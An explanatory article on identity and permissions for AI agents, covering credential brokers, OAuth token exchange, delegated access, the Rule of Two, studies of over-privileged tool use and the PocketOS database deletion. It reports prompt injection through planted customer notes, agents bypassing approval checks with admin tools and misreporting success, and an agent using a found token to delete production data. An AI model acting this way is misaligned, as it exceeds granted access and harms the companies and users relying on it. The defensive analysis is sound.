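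Here is how one call might work for the accounts agent, combining features of several of these designs:

1. The agent asks for all invoices due before September 1. It sends a session token, or a placeholder such as "billing key", but nothing that the billing system would accept.
2. The broker works out which agent and which session sent the request.
3. The broker compares the request with that agent's policy. The policy might allow the agent to read invoices, send mail to addresses on file, and send no more than 200 messages an hour.
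4. If the policy allows the request, the broker fetches the billing credential and attaches it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real secret only at this point.
5. The billing system checks the credential, returns the invoices and logs the broker's account.
6. The broker records the agent, the session, the request and its decision, and then passes the invoices back without the credential.

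ZenML's documentation includes a small demonstration that shows the logs from a call like this. The request leaves the agent's side with no credential, the proxy adds the authorization header, and a mock wiki accepts the request.

Suppose the agent reads the planted note and tries to email the customer list to a stranger. The mail account can email anyone, but the broker blocks the message at the third step because the address isn't on file. Even a narrow mail account usually lacks this limit on recipients.

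People often describe both arrangements as giving an agent a broad account, but they have quite different risks.

| | The agent holds the broad account | A broker holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent can do | Anything the account permits | Anything the broker's policy permits |
| What an intruder can take from the agent's machine | The credential | A session token or access to the broker, but not the credential |
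| What a new type of task requires | Usually nothing | Often a new rule |
| What the target system logs | The shared account | The broker's account, unless the broker also passes on the agent's identity |

The second column depends on how strict the broker's policy is. If the broker permits every request, a hijacked agent can do as much damage as if it held the account itself, although it still can't give the key away. A strict policy gives the agent narrow access even though the broker's account is broad.

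Someone still has to write that policy, which brings back part of the original problem. Brex tries to avoid most of the work with CrabTrap, a proxy that inspects every web request an agent makes. Brex describes the proxy as checking requests, as a broker would, but not as holding the agents' credentials. CrabTrap applies fixed rules first, and rules that deny a request override the others. If no rule matches, a language model checks the request against a plain-English policy and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Another tool drafts the policy from the agent's past traffic, and Brex can replay old requests against a new draft to see which decisions would change.

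Brex says a few days of traffic produced policies that matched human judgment on "the vast majority" of requests it had set aside for testing, but it gives no percentage. In one production use, the model judged fewer than 3% of requests because fixed rules handled the rest. These results are encouraging, but Brex is describing its own tool, which it calls experimental. A policy drafted from past traffic also reflects what the agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. If the agent routinely opened every customer record, the draft might well permit that.

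The judge is another weak point. CrabTrap passes requests to it as structured data so that text in a request can't be mistaken for part of the policy, but the model still reads that text, and Parkinson and colleagues note that attackers can subvert language models that act as monitors. CrabTrap also cuts off request bodies at 16 kilobytes. It warns the model about the cut, but the model can't evaluate the missing text.

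### What the broker concentrates

If the broker goes down, all 20 agents stop. A mistake in a shared rule affects every agent it covers. An intruder who takes over the broker can use every account behind it, which makes it an obvious target. Delinea says attackers commonly exploit privileged access management systems, which guard powerful accounts in a similar way. A broker that loses track of who is behind a request can also become a confused deputy.

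Companies may create brokers without meaning to. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile because they can use the full scope of any credential they hold. If a company gives a broad billing key to an MCP server it downloaded from the internet, that server becomes its broker, whether or not it is trustworthy.

The broker also controls only the requests that pass through it. If the agent has a built-in tool for running commands or opening web pages, it may be able to bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* lists three defenses, from weakest to strongest. A script can check whether the agent has tools that overlap with the broker's. The company can put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the broker. Or it can keep every long-lived credential on the broker, so that a tool that bypasses it has no secret to use. None of these defenses protects the broker itself,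 which needs its own isolation and a restricted list of administrators.

The billing system's log records only the broker's account, so, as with any shared account, it doesn't show which agent acted. *WriteGuard*, a post by Roe-Meschke and Johnson for the network company Cloudflare, describes a similar hypothetical case in which thousands of bug tickets are closed in an afternoon under the name of an engineer called Joe. Joe has several agents running, and it takes half an hour to find the one at fault. Repairing the tickets is harder, because Joe has also closed some by hand and those should stay closed. This is a particular problem for Lampson's approach, because a company that relies on undoing damage has to know which actions to undo, and it can't tell from a log that lists them all under one name.

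The usual reply is that the broker should pass on the agent's identity. With token exchange, the broker can trade the token it receives for one that the next system accepts and that can show on whose behalf the request is made. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a proposal for credentials that bind an agent to its human or organizational owner, so that an auditor can follow the chain back to a person. But the agent's name reaches the billing log only if the billing system reads and stores the extra information, which many older systems probably won't do.

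When agents share an account through a broker, investigators may have to match the billing log against the broker's own records, which can be much more detailed. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which someone can use to reconstruct a whole run. But an intruder who controls the broker may try to rewrite its records, so the company should store them where the broker can't alter them. *aiAuthZ* instead links its log entries in a chain, and its developers have tested what happens when someone edits or deletes an entry.

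Short-lived credentials limit what a thief gains by stealing from the broker. *AI Identity* reports that HashiCorp Vault, a store for secrets, now lets a program log in with its SPIFFE identity document instead of a separate password. A broker could log in this way and collect credentials that expire within minutes, so a stolen copy would soon be useless. An intruder who controls the running broker could still request new credentials until the intrusion was detected.

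Surapani and colleagues would go further and have the system issue authority to act only after checking the user, the policy and the particular call. A broker that worked this way would have to recognize each of the 20 agents and obtain a narrow permission whenever one had a legitimate use for it, but it would no longer need a permanently broad account.

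## The case for one lasting identity with temporary permissions

When one account holds both an agent's identity and its permissions, a company can narrow the permissions only by creating more accounts. Several vendors and researchers propose separating the two, so that a company may not have to choose between many narrow accounts and a few broad ones. Each agent would keep a single identity for as long as the company uses it. For each job, it would receive narrow permissions that expire automatically. The company with 20 agents would have 20 identities, each with access to almost nothing between jobs.

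Microsoft's July 2026 guidance recommends roughly this approach. Every agent should have its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. Time limits should apply to entitlements (activated roles, tokens and approvals) "rather than trying to create a new identity for every task". The agent keeps a minimal role for everyday work, gets a stronger one when a workflow needs it, and returns to the minimal one when the workflow ends.

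Microsoft worries about permissions that grow slowly. For example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team adds write access, often more than the fixes need, and nobody reviews the role afterward. With just-in-time access, the agent would have write access only while making a fix.

Microsoft claims that most real deployments keep identities stable, but gives no figures. The practice still makes sense, because it's hard to assign an owner to an identity that exists for only a few minutes, or to notice when it behaves unusually.

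Constantly creating identities would also mean a lot of administrative work, as Google Cloud's documentation suggests. Google derives an agent's identity from the resource that hosts it. If a company deletes an agent and deploys an identical replacement under the same name, the replacement gets a new identity, and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. The old grants stay in the company's policies, inactive, until someone removes them. This is a small nuisance if it happens twice a year, but if each of the 20 agents did each of its 5 types of task once a day and got a new identity every time, the company would create 36,500 identities a year.

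If identity is separate from permissions, someone still has to define the permissions. Each of the company's 300 combinations of agent, system and task type might need its own rule, but a thief can't log in with a rule as they could with a credential.

### One job from start to finish

When a clerk asks the accounts agent to send the reminders, the agent first has to prove which program it is. SPIFFE, a framework for short-lived identity documents, lets it do this without a stored password. Booth and colleagues point to SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE and checks a running program before issuing its identity document, a step called workload attestation. On Google Cloud, the document is a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

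Next, the program around the model asks an authorization server, the component that issues tokens, for access to the billing system on the clerk's behalf. It should ask for one system at a time, because under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), the internet standard for such requests, a request covers every listed scope at every listed system. If the program asked for "read" and "send" on billing, the customer database and mail together, it would request six rights (2 × 3) when the agent needs three, and one of the extra rights would let the agent read the mailbox.

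The authorization server then applies the company's policy. It checks whether this agent may act for this clerk and whether the job justifies the permission. (Working out what a job needs is a hard problem in its own right.) If the policy allows the request, the server carries out a token exchange. It receives a token that represents the clerk, and usually a second one that represents the agent, and returns a new token for the billing system. Decoded, the new token might look like this:

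```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" },
  "aud": "billing",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1791191400
}
```

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that issued the token |
| sub (subject) | The person on whose behalf the agent is acting |
| act (actor) | The agent that is acting |
| aud (audience) | The system that should accept the token |
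| scope | What the token permits there |
| exp (expiry) | When the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 9:10 a.m. UTC on October 5, 2026) |

The billing system checks the token's signature, expiry time, audience and scope. If the agent presents the same token to the mail system, the mail system should reject it because the audience is wrong, so the agent needs another token to send mail. Microsoft wants every tool and service to repeat these checks on every call. Otherwise, any integration that relies on an earlier component's checks becomes the weakest point.

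At 9:10 the token stops working. (The example token in Jones and colleagues' standard lasts only a minute.) Nobody has to remember to cancel it, and the agent keeps its identity for next Monday. A thief who finds the token on Tuesday can't use it. If the job runs once a week, the agent can read invoices for 10 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 0.1% of the time. But this percentage overstates the protection, because a planted note takes effect while the agent is reading records, when its permissions are live.

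Short-lived tokens also don't make access temporary by themselves. On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant a role directly to an agent's identity, and the grant outlasts any one token. The agent then has standing access, because it can get a new token whenever the old one expires. To make the access temporary, the company has to put a time limit on the grant or have the authorization server refuse a token when no job requires one.

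### Delegated access and the confused deputy

The accounts agent works for several people with different rights. It issues credit notes, which reduce what a customer owes. Suppose a junior clerk, who has no right to issue them, asks the agent to write off a friend's invoice. If the billing system checks only the agent's permissions, it will accept the request. This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. The clerk can exploit it without planting hidden instructions.

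Delegated access solves this by taking both parties' rights into account. The agent may do something for a user only if the user and the agent both have permission to do it, and only if the permission is among those issued for the task. If U stands for the user's permissions, A for the agent's and T for the task's, then:

effective permissions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The table leaves T aside for the moment and shows only the overlap between the agent's permissions and each clerk's.

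| Permission | Accounts agent | Senior clerk | Junior clerk | Agent for senior clerk | Agent for junior clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issue credit notes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The junior clerk can't use the agent to issue a credit note, and the senior clerk can't use it to read payroll. For the reminder job, T contains only the first three permissions, so the agent can't issue credit notes even when the senior clerk asks.

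Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build a similar rule into an access-control system. In their example, a user, Bob, delegates authority to an agent for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department, and Bob may view one of that department's folders, so the agent may view it too. When the hour is up, or when someone ends the session, the agent loses access and Bob keeps his. The system determines access from a live record of who has delegated what to whom, because a token's contents can't change after the server issues it.

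Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. If the agent impersonates the clerk, the billing system receives a token that identifies only the clerk, and it can't tell that an agent is involved. A delegation token, like the sample above, identifies both of them, so the billing system can check both. (It can also record both, which helps whoever reads the log later.)

Companies are sometimes tempted to skip the exchange and forward the clerk's own token unchanged. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS article, warns that this turns every tool that receives the token into a confused deputy. The other shortcut, making every call under the agent's own identity, forces every system to trust the agent unconditionally.

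AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat agent shared by sales and finance employees. The agent's own role gives it no access to the customer records table. When an employee asks a question, the agent submits that employee's signed identity token and receives credentials that expire after 900 seconds and give access only to the records of the employee's department. If a planted instruction leads the agent to look for finance records during a sales employee's session, the database rejects the query.

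AWS acknowledges a gap in its example. For documents in a searchable knowledge base, the agent's own code adds the department filter, and AWS's access policies can't check that the filter is there. An attacker who controlled the agent could presumably leave it out. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department, which brings back some of the splitting that supporters of narrow accounts recommend.

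The intersection rule also doesn't stop the late payer who plants a note asking the agent to email out the customer list. The clerk and the agent are both allowed to read customer records and send mail, and the reminder job needs both permissions. The late payer has no rights, but the rule doesn't take that into account because the token lists the clerk as the subject. So the rule works well against users who ask for more than they're allowed, but poorly against outsiders who get instructions into an authorized user's job. Only a tighter limit on the task, such as restricting mail to addresses already on file, would help against those outsiders.

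### Passing work to a sub-agent

Suppose the accounts agent asks a writing agent to draft the reminders. The writing agent also works for the marketing department, so its own permissions are to read customer records and to publish web pages. The accounts agent has three permissions for this job:

{read invoices, read customer records, send mail} ∩ {read customer records, publish web pages} = {read customer records}

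During this job, the writing agent can only read customer records. It can't publish web pages, because the accounts agent didn't have that right to pass on. An agent can pass on only the rights it has for the job, so if the writing agent hands part of the work to a third agent, that agent will get the same single permission or none.

Token exchange can record the chain by nesting one actor inside another. The writing agent would appear as the current actor, with the accounts agent nested inside it as the previous one, and the clerk would remain the subject. But Jones and colleagues tell the receiving system to base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields, and treat earlier actors as information only. The customer database therefore doesn't check whether the accounts agent had the right it passed on. The authorization server has to make sure permissions shrink at each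 exchange, and the standard leaves that to local policy.

Engineers are still working on the missing rules. In the April draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. In the June draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors as tokens are exchanged. Until a method like these becomes standard, a chain that crosses several vendors' products may lose part of its history.

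It can also be unclear what counts as shrinking. Removing "send mail" from a list of permissions clearly narrows it, but it's much less clear whether permission to edit one proposal is narrower than permission to read all the budgets. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to each field of work. They also describe a simpler control, a cap on how many times an agent can pass on its authority. A cap of zero forbids any handover, and a cap of one allows a single handover.

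Giving each agent narrower permissions doesn't limit what the agents do in total, either. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes that permission to two other agents. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Two separate tokens can't do this, because neither changes when the other agent buys something.

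### How Microsoft, Amazon and Google do it

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer a version of this design. All three give each agent its own identity, but they keep the credentials in different places.

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | Google Cloud Agent Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | Created from a blueprint that several agents can share | An entry in a central directory | A SPIFFE identifier tied to the resource that hosts the agent |
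| Proof of identity | The blueprint's credential; the agent has none of its own | A workload token that AWS issues | A 24-hour certificate |
| Acting for a user | Token exchange, usually with permissions an administrator approved | User consent, or token exchange without a new prompt | User consent, with the tokens in a vault |
| Acting alone | Permissions that an administrator approved | The agent's own credentials | The agent's identity, or a stored key or OAuth credential |

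The most unusual part of Microsoft's design is the blueprint, which its documentation of key concepts describes as a template that holds the credentials for every agent created from it. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, from the documentation for Azure in China, describes the token exchange. The clerk's token must be addressed to the blueprint. The blueprint then presents its own credential and receives an intermediate token tied to one agent. The agent submits both tokens, and Microsoft checks that they belong together before issuing a token for the target system. Microsoft says these final tokens preserve the user's identity and allow policy checks on both the user and the application.

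Fewer credentials are easier to guard, but someone who stole the blueprint's credential could probably request tokens for all of its agents. Microsoft advises against using a plain secret in production and prefers managed identities, which rotate credentials automatically. Agents can also inherit permissions that an administrator grants to their blueprint. If the company created all 20 agents from one blueprint and granted every permission there, the result would be close to one broad account shared by 20 separately named agents.

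Some systems accept only user accounts. A mailbox, for example, may need to belong to one, so Microsoft lets a company pair an agent with a user account. The accounts agent might then have both an identity and a user account, so "one identity per agent" doesn't always mean one account. Microsoft also separates an agent's owner, who manages it technically, from its sponsor, who is accountable for it to the business and decides how long it should exist.

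Amazon's version is closest to the token exchange described above. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), developers previously had to manage a separate consent process for each system an agent used. As of April 30, they can exchange a user's token for a narrower one that works on a single system and identifies both the user and the agent. In an example from AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*, an employee asks an agent for her benefits summary, and the HR application returns only the data she could see by logging in herself.

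The setup determines whether the target system receives both identities. In AWS's example with the sales and finance teams, the administrator sets the actor token for Salesforce to "None". Salesforce then looks up the employee and issues them a token. It probably receives only the employee's identity, which Jones and colleagues would call impersonation.

Google does the most to prevent the use of stolen tokens. Ordinary tokens work for whoever presents them, but Google binds its own to the agent's certificate, so a copy won't work on another machine. The agents do start with some standing access, which Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* lists as models and the agent's own logs, metrics, sessions and memories. That is a reasonable baseline, although an agent's memories could well include customer data from earlier jobs.

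In all three designs, the vendors provide a way to issue a narrow token but largely leave developers and administrators to decide which permissions to request for the reminder job.

### NIST's open questions

NIST has not settled on a design. Booth and colleagues wrote their draft, which was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026, largely as questions. They ask whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)", and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to connect its identity to that of the human who approves the action.

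The sample token suggests one answer to the question about fixed identities, which is to keep the agent's name the same from job to job and let the user, scope and expiry time change. That works less well for the very short-lived agents that Bengio and colleagues mention. Their lasting identity may have to belong to the program that creates them, much as Microsoft's blueprint outlasts any single agent.

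NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The standards it is considering include OAuth, SPIFFE, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing identities across many systems. The project will initially cover agents inside organizations, not those from untrusted outside sources. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for November 10, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as "planned". It doesn't indicate which answers the respondents favored.

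### Difficulties in practice

Some systems, perhaps including the company's billing system, accept only a fixed API key and can't read a token's scope or expiry time. Google offers a vault that stores the key and releases it once the agent proves its identity. But the key's permissions don't change, and an attacker who controls the agent may be able to copy the key and use it after the job ends. For these systems, it is safer to return to a broad account behind a broker, which keeps the key and can make the agent's access temporary by enforcing a time limit. Google's optional gateway does something similar with users' credentials, decrypting them itself so that the agent never sees them.

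Unattended jobs are harder to restrict. If the reminder job starts by itself every Monday, there is no clerk whose rights can limit the agent's. Microsoft has such agents use their own identity with permissions that an administrator approves, and AWS also sets permissions for the agent as a whole. In its sales and finance case, AWS warns that a token with such permissions carries broad access and that the agent is then responsible for filtering the data. Anyone who can influence the Monday job could then turn the agent into a confused deputy.

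Ibrahim and Li's system would not allow this, because its agents may act only under a user's delegation. The head of accounts could delegate the Monday job in advance with a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens without another sign-in. Microsoft supports refresh tokens for background work. But the job would then depend on someone who may change roles, and an attacker could steal the refresh token. It seems better to let the agent act under its own identity, with only the three permissions the job needs and only during a short window on Monday morning.

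A token can stay valid after its task ends. If the reminders take four minutes, a ten-minute token leaves six minutes in which a hijacked agent could keep reading invoices. Canceling the clerk's login wouldn't necessarily help, because Jones and colleagues' standard doesn't make the new token depend on the old one staying valid. Vendors also keep some tokens for reuse in later tasks. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* presents this as a convenience because the agent doesn't have to ask the user again, but it also means that permission for one task carries over to the next.

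The opposite problem arises when a task lasts longer than its token. AWS mentions data-processing jobs that run for hours or days. A 12-hour job with 15-minute credentials would need 48 of them, and if renewal is automatic, an attacker who controls the agent keeps access for all 12 hours. The company can end this early by refusing the next renewal, which is an advantage over a permanent key, but only if somebody notices the attack. But Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that after a timeout nobody may know whether the request went through.

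The authorization server concentrates risk much as a broker does. An intruder who controls it can issue a token for any agent and any user, and if it goes offline, agents with ten-minute tokens will stop within ten minutes. Longer-lived tokens would keep them running through a short outage but would also give thieves more time to use stolen ones. The server must also check which program is requesting a token. Jones and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

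Even an honest server can issue the wrong token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records this permission correctly, but the server issues a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the token is genuine and would also deliver the summary to Bob, because it never received the user's limits.

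## How much harm narrow permissions prevent

A token that lets an agent write to Bob as well as Alice does no harm until someone uses it to write to Bob. The possible damage depends on whether that someone is a thief with one copied credential or the agent itself, which can use everything it has access to.

### A stolen credential and a compromised agent

The company's 20 agents each use 3 of the 12 systems for 5 types of task, which makes 300 combinations of agent, system and task type. The table shows how many systems and combinations each way of dividing the accounts exposes, assuming that every account has exactly the permissions it needs.

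| One account for | A thief with one credential reaches | A compromised agent reaches |
|---|---|---|
| All agents together | 12 systems, 300 combinations | 12 systems, 300 combinations |
| Each agent | 3 systems, 15 combinations | 3 systems, 15 combinations |
| Each agent and system | 1 system, 5 combinations | 3 systems, 15 combinations |
| Each agent, system and task type | 1 system, 1 combination | 3 systems, 15 combinations |

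Dividing the accounts further keeps reducing what a credential thief can access. Once each agent has its own account, however, further division doesn't limit the harm a compromised agent can do, because the agent still holds credentials for all three of its systems.

The last row can improve, but only if the agent can't reach the credentials for its other tasks. With 300 accounts, the accounts agent has 15 credentials, of which the reminder job needs 3. If a broker releases only those 3, a compromised run still reaches three systems, but only 3 combinations instead of 15, so it can't issue a credit note, for example. If all 15 credentials sit in one configuration file, the company's work to create narrow accounts does nothing to limit misbehavior.

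Splitting accounts therefore protects against a misbehaving agent only if the company also splits the programs that hold them. It could run five programs, one for each type of task, with three credentials each. Even then, the reminder program must not be able to get a credit note just by requesting one from the credit-note program. Temporary permissions can set the same limit of 3 combinations without 300 accounts, provided the authorization server refuses requests for permissions that belong to other tasks.

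These counts weight all systems equally, though some are more valuable than others. Permission to make payments may be worth more to an attacker than read access to the other 11 systems. The counts also don't measure how many times an agent can misuse a permission. An agent allowed to send mail can send one bad message or ten thousand.

### Combinations that account reviews miss

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things behind the GitHub attack: private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, point out that the danger comes from the combination of permissions an agent holds rather than from any single call. A reviewer who checks accounts one at a time can therefore approve them all and miss the danger.

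Suppose the company has 60 accounts. The agent that handles accounting has a billing account that can read private invoices. It also has a customer database account that can read private records, including notes from customers, and a mail account that can only send. No single account has all three ingredients of the attack, so an auditor would probably approve each one, even though the agent has all three. To catch this, the auditor has to add up what each of the 20 agents can reach, which is harder with a longer list of accounts.

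Meta has proposed a limit called the "Agents Rule of Two". As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, an agent may have any two of the following in one session, but never all three:

- untrusted input
- sensitive data
- a channel that sends data out or changes something

The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because its last item includes changes. It would also cover a planted note that leads an agent to delete private records without sending them anywhere.

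Expiring permissions don't solve this by themselves. Suppose the authorization server gives the accounts agent a token to read customer records and issues one for mail only after the first expires. The agent never holds both tokens at once, but the records are still in its context, so it can paste them into a message. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore count every property the agent has had since the session began. The count resets only when the system discards the agent's context. The agent can't reset it by requesting a new session, and any sub-agents inherit it.

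Their proposal also makes extra permissions more expensive as an agent approaches the forbidden combination. The agent pays from a budget that refills over time. If φ is the share of the three properties that the session already has or would gain from the request, the system multiplies the price by:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1 with none of the properties, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request outright. The paper acknowledges that how well this would work in practice is an open question. The count also doesn't carry over when data passes to an unrelated agent. If the accounts agent saved the customer list to a shared folder, the marketing agent could later mail it out.

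For the reminder job, the easiest ingredient to remove is probably the strangers' text. The agent needs only a name, an address, an amount and a due date, and the customer database could return those fields without the notes. A customer might still hide an instruction in the name field, but a length limit would make that harder. Restricting mail to addresses on file wouldn't be enough, because the late payer who planted the note is a customer with an address on file and is due a reminder.

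Many agents can't easily do their jobs without all three. An agent that answers customers' questions about their accounts has to read what strangers write, look up private data and reply. The company therefore has to control what goes into the reply, which account permissions rarely do.

### How often agents use more power than they need

An agent can misuse broad permissions even without an attacker. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would be enough, and found that 6 of 11 models chose the powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

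The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Three tools are ordinary, and three are more powerful, for example because they skip an approval step or use administrator rights. Any of the six can finish the task alone, so an agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this.

In the scenarios, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always succeed. The agent gets five turns, and the researchers count a violation if it uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

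In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enroll a student who has met all the prerequisites for a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first called an ordinary enrollment tool, which returned an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrollment rules, then told the user that the enrollment had gone through.

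Violation rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Errors increased the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Some kinds of excess were much more common than others. Qwen3.5-397B took unnecessary administrator rights in 42.4% of the scenarios that tested for this, and bypassed a safety check in 45.7%. It acted on more users or records than necessary in only 13.1%. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. This suggests that a company with time to remove only some permissions should start with administrator functions and ways around approval.

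A later test qualifies the 30% figure. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. Two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% and 8% of scenarios when no tool failed, but their violation rates were 63% and 57% when the ordinary tools failed at first. High rates like these therefore describe agents that keep running into errors, which probably doesn't happen in most of their work.

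On the other hand, the violation rate excludes cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 committed violations in 18% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87%. A person who had seen three systems fail might also turn to a powerful one, so it's debatable how many of these choices were mistakes. A company worried about what powerful tools can do would still want to know about these choices.

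### Whether agents can learn restraint

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to reduce over-privileged choices much. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. On one model, it cut the score for harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. On another model, the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because an agent can use more privilege than a task needs even when the request is harmless, such as enrolling a student.

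Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of agents that stayed with ordinary tools, then rewarded the models for doing the same in simulations. The violation rate for Qwen3-8B fell to 27%, with little loss on general tests. But in both the training simulations and the test, ordinary tools fail once and then work, so some of the gain may come from learning that pattern.

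The later test tried two simpler remedies. One was an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level before using anything stronger. The other was a label on each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". The table covers six of the eight models, and each cell gives the percentage of scenarios before and after the model received both remedies.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
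|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 → 16.2 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

Four of these six models still used a powerful tool in more than a third of scenarios (second column), although the first column makes the problem look solved. Labels alone mostly changed the order in which models tried their tools. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, committed fewer violations with labels but used powerful tools more often overall (71.3%, up from 62.9%).

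The labels themselves had some effect. When the researchers replaced them with an irrelevant note about each tool's response time, no model improved meaningfully, and two got significantly worse. Labels with 30% of their costs set at random kept most of the benefit on the two models tested, which is useful because a company would probably make mistakes when labeling thousands of tools. But someone who could tamper with the labels could steer the agent, so the labels have to come from a trusted source.

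A model that avoids powerful tools can also leave work undone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used powerful tools least often at baseline, but it finished only about 20% of tasks. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The instruction alone raised completion to 32%, apparently because it told the model to retry.

Both studies are simulations, and neither measures damage. Llama-3.1-8B had a violation rate of 55.9% in the original study but 12.9% in the re-run, where it often called tools that didn't exist. The re-run used the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but didn't test it, so current models may behave better. The studies do show that asking a model to use less power is no substitute for withholding it. Parkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their labels, which they recommend as a low-overhead addition to enforcement.

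### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

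They agree on most of what happened. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume contained the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

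PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane said in an April 27 message, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Railway had recovered the data.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, so PocketOS had a separate credential for a separate job, as supporters of narrow accounts recommend. But the token could access everything in the account, so keeping it separate did nothing to limit the harm.

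The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be restricted to one environment. The token used here had account-wide access, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

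A token restricted to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion, because the database was in production. But someone who manages a company's web domains presumably needs access to production, where customers use them. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where they work, not which operations they can perform, so the narrowest one suitable for managing domains might still have been able to delete the database. Railway also offers OAuth with more detailed permissions, but designed it for outside apps. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the agent, and Crane is right to ask for one.

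The incident is also hard to classify as either a compromised agent or a stolen credential. Nobody gave the agent this token, but the agent could use it because it was in a file the agent could read. A company that lists only the credentials it has deliberately issued to an agent will underestimate what the agent can do. PocketOS could have prevented the incident by keeping the token off that machine.

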